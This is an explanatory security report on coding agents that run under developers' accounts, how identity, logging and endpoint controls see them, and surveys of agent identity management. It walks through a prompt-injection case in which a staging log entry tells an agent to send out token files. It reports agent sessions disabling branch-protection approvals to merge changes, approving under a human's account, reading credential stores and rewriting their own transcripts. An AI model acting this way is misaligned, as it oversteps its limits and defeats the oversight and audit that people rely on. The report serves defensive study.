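# Coding agents as unmanaged identities in company security

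## What is a coding agent, and whose permissions does it use?

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands in repeated steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works until the job is finished or it needs an answer. A local agent runs on the developer's machine, while other agents run in a remote environment that the provider or the developer's company operates.

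Companies control access to their systems through identities. An identity is a record that stands for one person or one program. Administrators attach permissions to it, along with credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity or grant access. Identity and access management (IAM) systems control who or what can use each resource and record that use. They were developed around employees and around software with its own accounts, such as a nightly backup job. A local coding agent usually has no account of its own. It works under the account of the developer who started it, so the company's systems often cannot tell the two apart, limit the agent separately, or switch it off without locking out the developer.

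### The loop

The AI model inside an agent cannot touch a computer. It takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program does the rest, and Anthropic, in *How Claude Code works*, calls that program the harness. It supplies file access, the ability to run commands, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together, as Anthropic lists them in the product's glossary. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Stripped of detail it runs as follows:

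1. The agent program assembles a prompt. This contains built-in instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a note of the current folder, and the developer's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
4. If the model returned a tool call, the agent program runs it. For a shell command, that means starting a new process on the machine.
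5. The agent program adds the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. One developer request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. Anthropic gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The developer types none of these commands, and nobody could have listed them in advance, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

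### Why the commands run as the user

The process in step 4 inherits its permissions from the process that started it, its parent. On Linux, it receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*. These whole numbers identify accounts and groups of accounts on the machine. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the IDs against the file's owner and access rules.

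Suppose a developer, Alice, has user ID 1000. Her terminal runs as 1000, and so do the agent she starts from it and every command the agent starts. A few special programs change their effective ID when they launch, which lets an ordinary user run an administrator's command after typing a password, but all other programs keep the ID they inherited. macOS and Windows differ in the details, but the result is the same. The kernel's permission check is the same whether Alice typed a command or the model requested it. File permissions can keep other accounts on the laptop from reading Alice's private keys, but they don't stop a process that runs as Alice.

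Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested how far inherited permissions reach in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each agent in an isolated container and judged the results from the files and processes left behind, not the agent's own account. In one test, Gemini CLI's file-editing tool refused to write outside the project folder even with approvals switched off. A shell command could write to the same place, and the agent used the shell in all five runs with a real model. Sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts for parts of a job, could write outside the project exactly when their parent could in all 45 runs. In all three products, a process could also read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include secret keys.

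Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged mode, which the operating system reserves for its own core. The title could mislead, because an agent gets its user's authority, which on a company laptop may be much less than an administrator's. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has no internal level with fewer rights for handling text from strangers.

Inherited permissions also set an upper limit on what an agent can do, and some products start well below it. As of June 2026, Codex's defaults on a developer's machine let commands write only in the current workspace and gave them no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These limits come from a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on a running program. The sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool but not tools from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting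 agents to other tools and data; Bolin writes that those must enforce their own limits. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands was off until a user or administrator turned it on. Even then, its default settings let commands read credential files such as those in `~/.ssh/`, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns. Without a sandbox, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

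### What Alice's agent can reach

Alice's team has a test that passes on her laptop but fails in staging, a copy of the production system where the company tries out changes before release. She opens a terminal in the project folder, starts her agent and asks it to fix the test. Like many developers, she can access staging from her laptop. She has an SSH key, which opens a remote session on a server, a cloud provider's command-line tool that she logged in to that morning, and a file containing a deployment token. The token is a bearer token, meaning that it works for anyone who has it.

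Assume that no sandbox is on. Before the agent has run anything, its process already has the following within reach:

- every file that Alice can read, including her other projects and the file with the deployment token
- every server that accepts her SSH key, and production is among them if the company uses the same key for both
- everything her cloud role allows, since the command-line tool attaches her login to any command it receives
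- whatever the release system will do for someone who presents the token
- secrets in the environment of her other running programs
- any outside service she has connected to the agent through MCP
- the agent's own stored login

The agent can use a secret without seeing it. If the model requests a command that lists the staging databases, the agent program runs the cloud tool, the tool adds Alice's login, and only the list of databases comes back into the prompt. Anthropic describes the scope this way: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

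Some common habits shrink the list. If the SSH key has a passphrase, or is a hardware key that needs a touch, the file alone is not enough. Cloud logins often expire within a day. The agent also may not use everything it can reach. For example, a model that finds the bug in the test code may never use the cloud tool. The job probably requires the project folder, the test command and the staging logs, but the agent can reach much more from the laptop.

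### Six properties of a managed identity

Access control relies on four operations. Identification is claiming a name, as when a request arrives as "alice". Authentication is checking that claim, usually with a credential. Authorization is deciding what the named party may do. Audit is keeping a record so that someone can later establish who did what.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". When Alice's agent contacts a staging server, all four operations take place, and each identifies the agent as "Alice". The agent is not a principal in its own right. Li and colleagues make the same point about coding agents in general.

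The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to ask how the same operations should apply to AI agents. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), invites comment and sets no rules. Its questions include how access systems can distinguish agents from humans, how companies should issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how logs can link an action to the agent that took it.

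We can turn these concerns into a test by checking Alice's agent against the six properties of a managed identity (in the general sense, not Microsoft's cloud feature of that name). The agent does poorly on them.

| Property | What it requires | Alice's local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | The company has a record of this agent | No. At most, a list shows that Alice has a licence for the product |
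| Owned | A named person answers for it | In practice Alice, though no record links the two |
| Own credentials | It proves itself with keys that nobody else uses | No. The SSH key, cloud login and token are hers |
| Limited permissions | It can do only what its work needs | Not through its account. Product settings may narrow what its commands can do |
| Own log entries | Records name the agent | Not on the server or in the cloud. A transcript exists on the laptop |
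| Revocable alone | Someone can cut it off and leave everyone else working | Partly. Someone can stop the program, but revoking the credentials stops Alice too |

The last two rows need some qualification. Claude Code keeps a local record of each message, tool call and result, and it may add a line to a code commit that credits Claude as co-author, although a setting can change or remove that line. However, in tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts when approvals were off. Stopping the agent's work can also fail. In five runs out of five, Claude Code's own tool for stopping background tasks reported success while the underlying process kept running.

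Alice's text editor and web browser use her account much as the agent does and would also fail most of the six tests, yet hardly anyone thinks a company should register her text editor. The agent differs because of step 5 of the loop. Its next command depends on whatever text the last one returned, while an editor carries out what Alice types.

### Two accounts that people confuse

Alice logs in to the agent with her company account, but that account is different from the one that matters in staging. A security team that knows only about the login might wrongly conclude that the agent is under identity management.

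Alice uses the first account to sign in to the agent product. Codex accepts either a ChatGPT login or an API key, and the choice determines which administrator controls and data-handling policies apply, according to OpenAI's *Authentication*. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code accepts several kinds of account, and its enterprise plan adds single sign-on and role-based permissions. This first account determines who pays for the model, how long the provider keeps the data and which company settings apply to the agent.

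The second account is Alice's user account on the laptop, which the commands run under. Its permissions, and any credentials stored in it, determine what the commands can do to files, servers and databases.

A company has to revoke an agent's product login and its access to company systems separately. If the company removes Alice from its ChatGPT workspace, Codex can no longer get answers from the model through that login, but the SSH key and the deployment token still work for any other program on the laptop, including a second coding agent. If the company instead disables only her cloud role, the agent can still answer questions and edit code, but its cloud commands fail.

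Two complications make this confusion more likely. If a company buys its model access through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the same cloud login may be used both to bill for the model and to access the staging environment. Alice may also be using a different product account than she thinks. If her environment contains an Anthropic API key, Claude Code uses it instead of her subscription once she has approved it, and non-interactive runs always use the key. A key from an old side project could therefore put company work under different data policies.

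The product login is another secret stored on the laptop. Codex keeps it in the operating system's credential store or in a plain text file, and OpenAI advises users to treat that file like a password.

### Impersonation and delegation

When the agent restarts a staging server with Alice's key, the server's log shows that Alice restarted it. This is impersonation, which means acting under another's identity so that systems and logs record only that identity. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since Alice started the agent and wanted its help, and the scripts she runs also act under her identity.

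The alternative is delegation, in which the agent would have its own identity and act for Alice. The log would record both, for example as "Alice's agent, on behalf of Alice". The server could then let Alice restart it but refuse the same request from the agent. Booth and colleagues list delegation as an area of interest for the NIST project, and describe it as linking a specific user to an agent so that someone stays accountable for what the agent does. Delegation needs a token that names both the agent and the user, and servers that read both names.

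An agent that runs in the cloud instead of on a laptop can still use its user's permissions. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, Alice's GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent works. A proxy adds it to the agent's requests after they leave that machine. GitHub still limits what the session may change to the access Alice connected, so the agent makes each change with her permissions.

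### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), is that every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle matters even when there is no attacker. If the model wrongly concludes that the test fails because of stale data and requests a command that wipes a database, the loss depends on which databases Alice's login can wipe.

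Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because somebody has to know what the job needs. A backup program reads certain folders and writes to one place every night, but "fix the failing test" might take a one-line edit or require access to the staging servers. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

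Besides accidents, there is the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which gave the problem its name, tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about a company that sold computer time. Users could run a shared compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions instead of the user's, so the billing records were lost.

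The compiler ran as written. The fault, according to Hardy, was that it had two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Having the compiler check for forbidden file names fails, he argues, because the list of sensitive files keeps growing. The company tried a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having one.

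A coding agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which the model treats text the agent reads as instructions. For example, Alice's agent might fetch the staging logs to see why the test fails. One log entry contains text that an outsider typed into a form on the staging site, worded as an order to collect the contents of token files and send them to a certain address. The agent program adds the logs to the prompt, as it does with all output. The model takes the entry for an instruction and requests a command to carry it out, which the agent program runs as Alice. The outsider can do this without having access to her laptop or the token.

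The weak point is that the model receives everything in one stream of text. Codex labels the parts of its prompt, and Bolin explains that the labels indicate how much weight each part should have, with the provider's and developer's messages above the user's. A model can learn to follow these labels, but nothing forces it to. Li and colleagues argue that a rule in the prompt cannot act as a security boundary, because it reaches the model along with the text it is meant to control. They measured whether boundaries exist, not how often attacks succeed. Both vendors acknowledge the risk. OpenAI warns that prompt injection can make the agent fetch and follow untrusted instructions, and Anthropic describes several safeguards but adds that no system is completely immune.

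Li and colleagues call this the confused deputy "in the original sense", which is nearly right. Hardy's compiler confused its own authority with its user's, whereas Alice's agent has only her authority and confuses her instructions with those of whoever wrote the log entry. This matters when deciding whether to give the agent its own identity, because the compiler's own authority was what let the user destroy the billing file. A separate identity for Alice's agent would put its name in the logs and could limit what an injected instruction achieves, but the model could still mistake an outsider's text for a request from Alice.

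## Which existing security controls see a coding agent, and which miss it?

Beyond Identity, which sells identity software, says existing controls miss coding agents altogether. Its March 2026 article, contributed to The Hacker News, calls Claude Code a new category of actor that "operates entirely outside those controls", meaning the identity and access controls that security teams built for people and service accounts. The article also says the agent acts before any network tool can see it and leaves no audit trail that existing security systems were built to capture. The rest of the article presents a Beyond Identity product meant to fill the gap. The company's interest in the claim is a reason to test it one control at a time.

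Suppose Alice's agent, still working on the test that fails in staging, does four things in one morning. It reads the file that holds the deployment token, lists the staging databases with the cloud provider's command-line tool, opens an SSH session on a staging server to read the logs, and pushes a commit to the company's code repository. The company has eight common kinds of security control in place.

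| Control | What it checks | What it records when the agent acts | Separates agent from Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on and multi-factor login | That Alice is present when a session starts | Her login that morning, and nothing for commands that reuse the session | Rarely |
| Access reviews | Whether each account still needs its permissions | Alice's roles, with no entry for the agent | No |
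| Privileged-access tools | Who may open a powerful session, and what happens in it | Each command, if the connection passes through the tool | Only if the agent signs in as itself |
| Secret vaults | Who may fetch a secret | A fetch by Alice, and nothing once a copy is on the laptop | No |
| Endpoint detection | Whether programs on the laptop behave like an attack | Processes, and which process started them | Often, for products it recognises |
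| Network proxies | Where traffic goes and what it contains | Connections, and commands too if the proxy decrypts model traffic | Sometimes |
| Cloud audit logs | Who called which cloud function | Each call, under Alice's role | Only on certain routes |
| Code-repository logs | Who changed or approved code | Commits and approvals, usually under Alice's account | Only if the agent signs its work |

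### Logins and access reviews

Single sign-on gives employees one login for many company systems, and multi-factor authentication requires further proof, such as a code from a phone. Alice passed both checks at nine o'clock when she logged in to the cloud tool, which stored a temporary credential on her laptop. The agent's request an hour later uses that credential, so neither check runs again.

*Understanding CloudTrail events*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes a sample entry from CloudTrail, the AWS audit log. The entry records a command that a user named Mary_Major ran at 21:33 in a session that began at 21:11. It gives her user name, her access key and whether she used a second factor. The second-factor field describes the login 22 minutes earlier, so it would hold the same value if an agent had issued the command.

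Persona (2026), a vendor of identity checks, argues that an agent can satisfy all three classic authentication factors (something the user knows, has or is) through legitimate delegation. Alice's agent doesn't have to supply any of them, because she already has. Multi-factor login does stop the agent if the company requires fresh proof for each sensitive action, such as a touch on a hardware key. Alice must then supply that proof, so the protection depends on whether she looks at what she is approving.

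Some logins do identify the program. If Alice connects her agent to the MCP server that AWS runs, she can use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. According to AWS, CloudTrail then records the authorisation with the client program's ID. This record depends on Alice choosing OAuth.

In an access review, which happens every few months, a manager receives a list of accounts and permissions and confirms or removes each one. The manager decides whether Alice needs her staging role, but nobody asks whether her agent should have it too, although the case for that may be weaker. AWS notes in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because human judgment serves as a safeguard, and that an agent which inherits those credentials acts without that judgment.

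The reviewer's list is also incomplete. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, points out that the tokens a session creates don't appear in the identity inventory and have no named owner. Connections through MCP are just as easy to miss. When the software company Elastic started recording its employees' agents, it found more than 300 distinct MCP servers in use, 86% of them by only one or two people, according to its *13 million tool calls*. Until then, its list had included only the servers people remembered to mention.

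An access review still has some effect. If the manager removes Alice's right to delete databases, her agent loses it at the same moment.

### Privileged-access tools and secret vaults

Privileged-access tools guard the accounts that can do the most damage. Alice requests a session through a gateway instead of holding a permanent administrator password, and the gateway opens the connection for a limited time and records what happens in it. hoop.dev's *Audit logging for AI coding agents on AWS* describes a commercial gateway of this type. The gateway checks each command against a policy, holds risky ones for a person to approve, sends requests to AWS under its own credential, and masks sensitive fields in the reply.

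Such a gateway can stop a coding agent as readily as a person, but only if the traffic goes through it. If the staging server also accepts Alice's SSH key directly, the agent can connect that way and the gateway records nothing. hoop.dev describes the agent as connecting with its own validated identity, but if Alice's agent uses her login to the gateway, the gateway attributes the session to her.

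A secret vault is a central store for passwords, keys and tokens that releases them only to authorised callers and logs each release. If a coding agent uses the vault's command-line tool to fetch a secret while Alice is logged in, the vault checks her permissions, releases the secret and logs a fetch by Alice. The log records the correct account but doesn't show that an agent made the request.

A vault doesn't control or log the use of copied secrets, such as the deployment token on Alice's laptop. Keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs, according to NIST's post on agent identity (discussed later in this section). Elastic's records suggest that agents come across them often, since its agents "constantly" read `.env` files, where developers commonly keep connection settings and passwords. Most of those reads were probably part of ordinary work,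 and a vault would not have logged any of them.

### Endpoint detection

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the laptop. It records which processes start, what they open and where they connect, and it looks for behaviour typical of an intruder. It is therefore better placed than the other controls to observe a local agent. But Elastic, which makes EDR software, writes that an agent's actions are "indistinguishable from the developer doing the same things", because they happen under the developer's account and inside processes the developer launched.

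EDR products have long caught unknown malware by its actions, for example when a document editor starts a shell, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that behaviour can't separate coding agents from ordinary software on a developer's workstation. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands between messages, but build tools and editor extensions also start shells and connect to remote services all day.

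Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools may notice some coding agent activity but mistake it for a human attacker's. *AI Coding Agents Triggering EDR* (CryptoKatie, 2026), a security forum post, summarises research by the security company Sophos, which found that Cursor, Claude Code and Codex set off detection rules meant for human attackers. According to the post, the agents frequently opened the Windows Credential Store and tried to decrypt browser credentials to help with logins. This is a second-hand account, so the details may be off.

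Security tools are better at recognising a coding agent than at judging its behaviour. EDR records each process together with its parent, so if the parent of a shell command is the Claude Code program, the command came from the agent. Elastic's "indistinguishable" is therefore too strong where a tool keeps this ancestry and recognises the program at the top. By June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that Defender could discover more than 25 types of local agent and MCP server on managed Windows and macOS devices. According to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, Defender lists each agent's related process, device and user, any configured MCP servers it detects, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. Defender can also block malicious instructions before certain agents act on them, a feature that is generally available on Windows.

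The approach covers only products that the vendor supports. If the agent writes a script and Alice runs it herself the next day, the process record shows her terminal as the parent, not the agent. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* also excludes agents inside a virtual machine, a container or the Linux environment built into Windows, because the host cannot observe processes there. A company that puts its agents in containers to limit their access may therefore lose sight of their commands unless it also monitors activity inside the containers.

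### Network proxies

A network proxy sits between the company's computers and the internet. It can block forbidden destinations, and if it decrypts traffic, it can look for confidential data on the way out. Beyond Identity argues that such tools act too late, because the agent has already read the file and run the command by the time a monitor flags odd traffic.

This is correct for the first of Alice's four events, because reading the token file produces no network traffic by itself. When the agent opens an SSH session or calls the cloud, the proxy may record a connection from Alice's laptop that looks the same as one she made herself.

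However, a proxy can capture more of the agent's activity than the article suggests. Claude Code's model runs on a remote server, so each tool call and result crosses the network. If the company decrypts traffic to the model provider at its proxy, the proxy receives the text of each command before the laptop runs it. It also receives the token if the agent read the token file into its prompt.

To inspect this traffic, the proxy needs software that can interpret the provider's message format, and the agent program has to accept the company's certificate. Nothing reaches the proxy if Alice uses a model that runs on her laptop, or works from home without a company connection. The proxy would also collect a lot of source code and conversation, which the company might not want to store. Still, the phrase "before any network-layer security tool can see it" applies to companies that don't decrypt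 this traffic, not to coding agents in general.

### Cloud audit logs

When the agent lists the staging databases, CloudTrail or its equivalent records the call under Alice's role. AWS confirms that a command an agent runs in the shell goes directly to the cloud with the developer's existing credentials, without the fields that would mark it as an agent's.

AWS does mark an agent's calls when the agent works through one of the MCP servers that AWS itself runs. The AWS service adds fields to every resulting request, so the caller cannot forge them. The log entry still gives Alice's role, but it also names the MCP server as the service that made the call. The company has to switch on a category of logging called data events to capture these entries. Administrators can use the same fields in a permission rule, for example to refuse deletions that come through an MCP server while still letting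 Alice delete things by hand.

AWS points out that a rule blocking deletions through the MCP server does not stop the agent from running the equivalent command in a shell, if it also has one. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI's shell bypassed its file-editing tool in the same way.

Several vendors have added weaker marks that also cover the shell. They use the user-agent string, a short description of itself that a program sends with each request:

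- Amazon's own coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, puts an identifier into the string when it runs the AWS command-line tool. Companies can write permission rules that depend on it, according to AWS News' *Controlling AWS API calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025), such as allowing the assistant to read but not write.
- GitHub changed its command-line tool in version 2.89.0 so that the string records when an agent invoked the tool.
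- The AWS command-line tool adds a session ID, which changes after 30 minutes without activity. Classmethod's *Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable* (2026) found the ID in CloudTrail entries and suggested that it could group the commands of one session. It gives no hint of whether a person or an agent issued them, and the user can turn it off.

These marks help an investigator who already trusts the laptop. They are poor evidence when the program may be hostile, because the calling software writes the string and can omit the mark or copy another program's.

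The permission check that comes before the log entry still works as before. AWS notes that if Alice's role cannot delete stored files, the agent cannot delete them through an MCP server or the shell.

### Code-repository logs

Repository logs vary most, because what they record depends on which agent Alice uses. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which runs in the cloud, is listed as the author of its own commits. The person who gave it the task is listed as co-author, and each commit message links to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes matching fields in the audit log for enterprise customers, which mark the actor as an agent, identify the session and name the person who initiated it. This is delegation in the sense of the previous section, with both the agent and the person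 on record.

Claude Code can leave the opposite record of similar work on GitHub. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents and found that Claude Code posts replies to code reviewers under the human's GitHub account, with only a label in the text to distinguish them from the human's own replies.

Git history can fail to identify most of a coding agent's commits. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) reports on a project to produce a computer-checked proof, in which language-model sessions generated all 2,778 commits in the repository. Only 788 of them (28.4%) carry any sign of an agent, and Git attributes the rest to people. Early on, agents in local terminals inherited the machine's default Git credentials, and the team set up separate bot identities only later.

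A company also cannot reliably tell afterwards which commits an agent wrote. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the signatures from agents' commits and trained detectors to recognise them, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. But agents had written only about 6% of the commits in the test, and at that share the best detector had a precision of 0.332, so roughly two in three of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Some of those labels may be wrong, since an unsigned agent commit counts as human. The detectors could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but a flag would be weak evidence that an agent wrote a particular commit.

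Approvals matter more than commits, because many companies require a second person to approve a change before it enters the product. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this rule at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers where Manji is technical lead. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, a review of how a service company protects its customers' data. Manji's Claude Code sessions worked through Manji's own GitHub account. Excluding merges by an automatic update bot, all 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October 2026 had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change itself also carried an agent's mark.

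GitHub's control worked as configured in all these cases. Its record shows two people where there may have been none, and an auditor would have no way to notice. Some approvals relayed Manji's own decision and others were left to the session, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which was which. The 27% comes from one small company that used agents unusually heavily, so it is weak evidence about other firms. The same thing could happen anywhere an agent can use a reviewer's account.

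The same account could also change the rules. Before 3 October, agent sessions had repeatedly switched off the approval requirement, merged a change and switched the requirement back on. On 29 September a script did this in about ten seconds. Manji reconstructed these events from the team's change log and the laptop's session transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days.

### NIST's diagnosis

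NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on public comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. It argues that companies are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have fought for decades, and Alice's laptop has examples of most of them. The agent shares her SSH key, so the key no longer identifies a single party. The deployment token is a bearer token that may last for months, and her cloud role is broader than the task requires. The post also warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

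According to Fisher and Galluzzo, running agents under local user accounts undermines non-repudiation, which is the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. If someone deletes a staging database with Alice's credentials, neither the company nor Alice can use the cloud log to prove whether she did it. Manji's approvals are an actual case of this, since even the account's owner could not say afterwards which decisions had been made in person.

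User accounts never perfectly proved who had acted. A script Alice wrote, or a colleague at her unlocked laptop, would leave the same log entry as Alice herself. Manji concludes that agents "did not create new kinds of control failure" but exercised old weaknesses more often, which fits NIST's view that the problems are familiar. Alice can usually be held responsible for what her own script does, because she wrote it. It is harder to hold her responsible for an agent's commands, which she did not write and in many cases did not read.

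The post's other objection is that local agents make it hard to keep a central repository of agent identities. When Alice joins the company, an administrator creates her account and can record an owner and set limits. She creates her agent by typing a command in a terminal, with nobody else involved. Microsoft's inventory partly serves as a register, but it counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on Alice's laptop is a single entry. A security team can see from the inventory that Alice uses Claude Code, but the inventory doesn't give the agent a credential that the team could revoke.

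### How far the vendor's claim holds

Controls that decide what an account may do also apply to a coding agent using that account, so Beyond Identity's "entirely outside" is wrong for them. These controls include cloud permissions, server accounts and protected branches, as well as a privileged-access gateway if there is no way around it. They limit the agent to what Alice may do, unless her account can also change the rules, as Manji's could. This is considerable protection for a company whose developers have narrow permissions.

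Most controls that record activity, including login, vault, cloud and repository logs, capture the agent's actions but attribute them to Alice. Beyond Identity's narrower claim, that the agent leaves no audit trail existing systems were built to capture, is closer to the truth, but the agent does leave a trail under the wrong name. This can be worse for an investigator than a missing entry, because an entry naming Alice may end the questions that a gap would raise.

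Existing controls miss coding agents completely only in particular places. Access reviews have no entry for the agent. Vaults lose track of secrets once someone copies them out, proxies miss files that the agent reads but doesn't send anywhere, and endpoint software on the host can miss what happens inside a container. The claim that controls miss agents has become outdated fastest for endpoint detection, because Defender's inventory and blocking features now cover the product that Beyond Identity's article used as its example. A company that uses neither these features nor an equivalent is still close to the situation the article describes.

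## How many organisations manage their agents as identities?

Estimates run from about a fifth of organisations to about two thirds, and much of the spread arises because the surveys asked different questions. The estimates cover AI agents in general, including customer-service chatbots and agents that reset passwords. None of the surveys below gives separate identity results for coding agents.

Four surveys come closest to answering this question. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran two of them. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on one, and *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reports on the other. Semperis, which sells recovery software for company identity systems, hired the polling firm Censuswide for *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era*. The analyst firm Omdia published its results in an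 e-book, *AI Agents and Identity Security* (Thiemann, 2026), and its analyst Todd Thiemann gave another result in a TechTarget article, *Identity security for AI agents*.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Which identity does an agent typically act under? | 36% chose a dedicated identity, 31% a human user's |
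| Baron | Aembit | The same 228 | What typically determines an agent's access? | 18% chose the agent's own permissions |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Oasis Security, which sells management of software identities | 383 IT and security professionals, August–September 2025 | Do you have documented, formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities? | 78% do not |
| Semperis | Semperis | 1,100 organisations in eight countries, early 2026 | "Are AI identities registered, authenticated, and authorized in your organization?" | 65% yes, 27% partially |
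| TechTarget (Omdia data) | BeyondTrust, which sells identity security | 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America, January 2026 | Are agents a distinct category of identity, or another type of software identity? | "A slight majority" chose distinct |

### Why the answers differ

Respondents to the Aembit survey could choose several kinds of identity, so their answers add up to 174%. A company that gives its customer-service agent a dedicated account but lets coding agents use developers' accounts could have chosen both. The 36% is therefore the share of respondents who reported dedicated identities for at least some agents. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so it doesn't establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity. The most common answer, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, an account belonging to a running program. Such an account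 can have its own credentials and limited permissions, so it may already meet much of the test that Alice's agent failed.

The question about access is more revealing, because an agent can have its own name and still work with someone else's permissions. Only 18% of respondents said that access typically depends on the agent's own permissions, while 23% said it depends on the permissions of the person making the request, 25% chose predefined rules, and 16% didn't know.

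The 65% in the Semperis survey looks much better, but the question combines registration, authentication and authorisation, and "AI identities" can mean several things. Alice signs in to her agent product with a company login, so her security manager could truthfully answer yes even though the agent's commands run under her laptop account. It is plausible that respondents read the question this way, because 57% of organisations that track AI identities use the same system for them as for people.

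The survey that Oasis sponsored has a similar problem. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked what counts as an AI identity, most respondents selected service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots, so the missing policies are largely about keys and accounts. Those gaps still matter when an agent can reach a deployment token. According to the accompanying press release, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), 24% of organisations take more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure.

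Omdia's "slight majority" reflects opinions about how to classify agents, not how organisations manage them. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a slight majority may not differ from half. In Thiemann's e-book, only 11% of the same respondents listed a lack of distinct agent identities among the identity risks that concern them most, compared with 29% for data privacy.

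### What respondents can know

Some of the surveys show gaps in what respondents know about their own systems. In Baron's survey, a third didn't know how often their agents' credentials change. TechIntelPro reports on another Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 68% were highly confident in their visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about within the past year. Both can be true, since a company may feel more confident after searching for agents and finding some. But respondents who had not yet searched could report only the agents they had on record.

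A survey respondent can also describe a policy accurately but miss what happens in practice. In October, someone at Manji's company could truthfully have told a pollster that every change needed approval from a second account, even though agent sessions were giving some of those approvals.

The sponsors all sell products that address the problem they asked about, and Aembit and Oasis helped write the questionnaires they paid for. This has probably affected the presentation more than the answers. Semperis, for example, got the most reassuring result in the table and published it as "only 65%". According to the summary of Baron's report, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the body of the report, 32% can do so "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including any who can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace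 an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

All of these respondents were professionals who chose to answer, and Omdia paid its respondents. The samples therefore don't represent companies in general, and the true uncertainty is larger than the sampling margins.

### How many have had an incident?

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and APIs, has published the highest figure. Gravitee (2026) surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents and reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident involving an agent in the past twelve months. Its examples of what agents had done include deleting databases without permission and acting on outdated or incomplete information, which many companies would call an ordinary error. In a later press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at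 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), Gravitee omitted the word "suspected" and wrote that over 80% of firms in all major industries were reporting "security breaches and data leaks".

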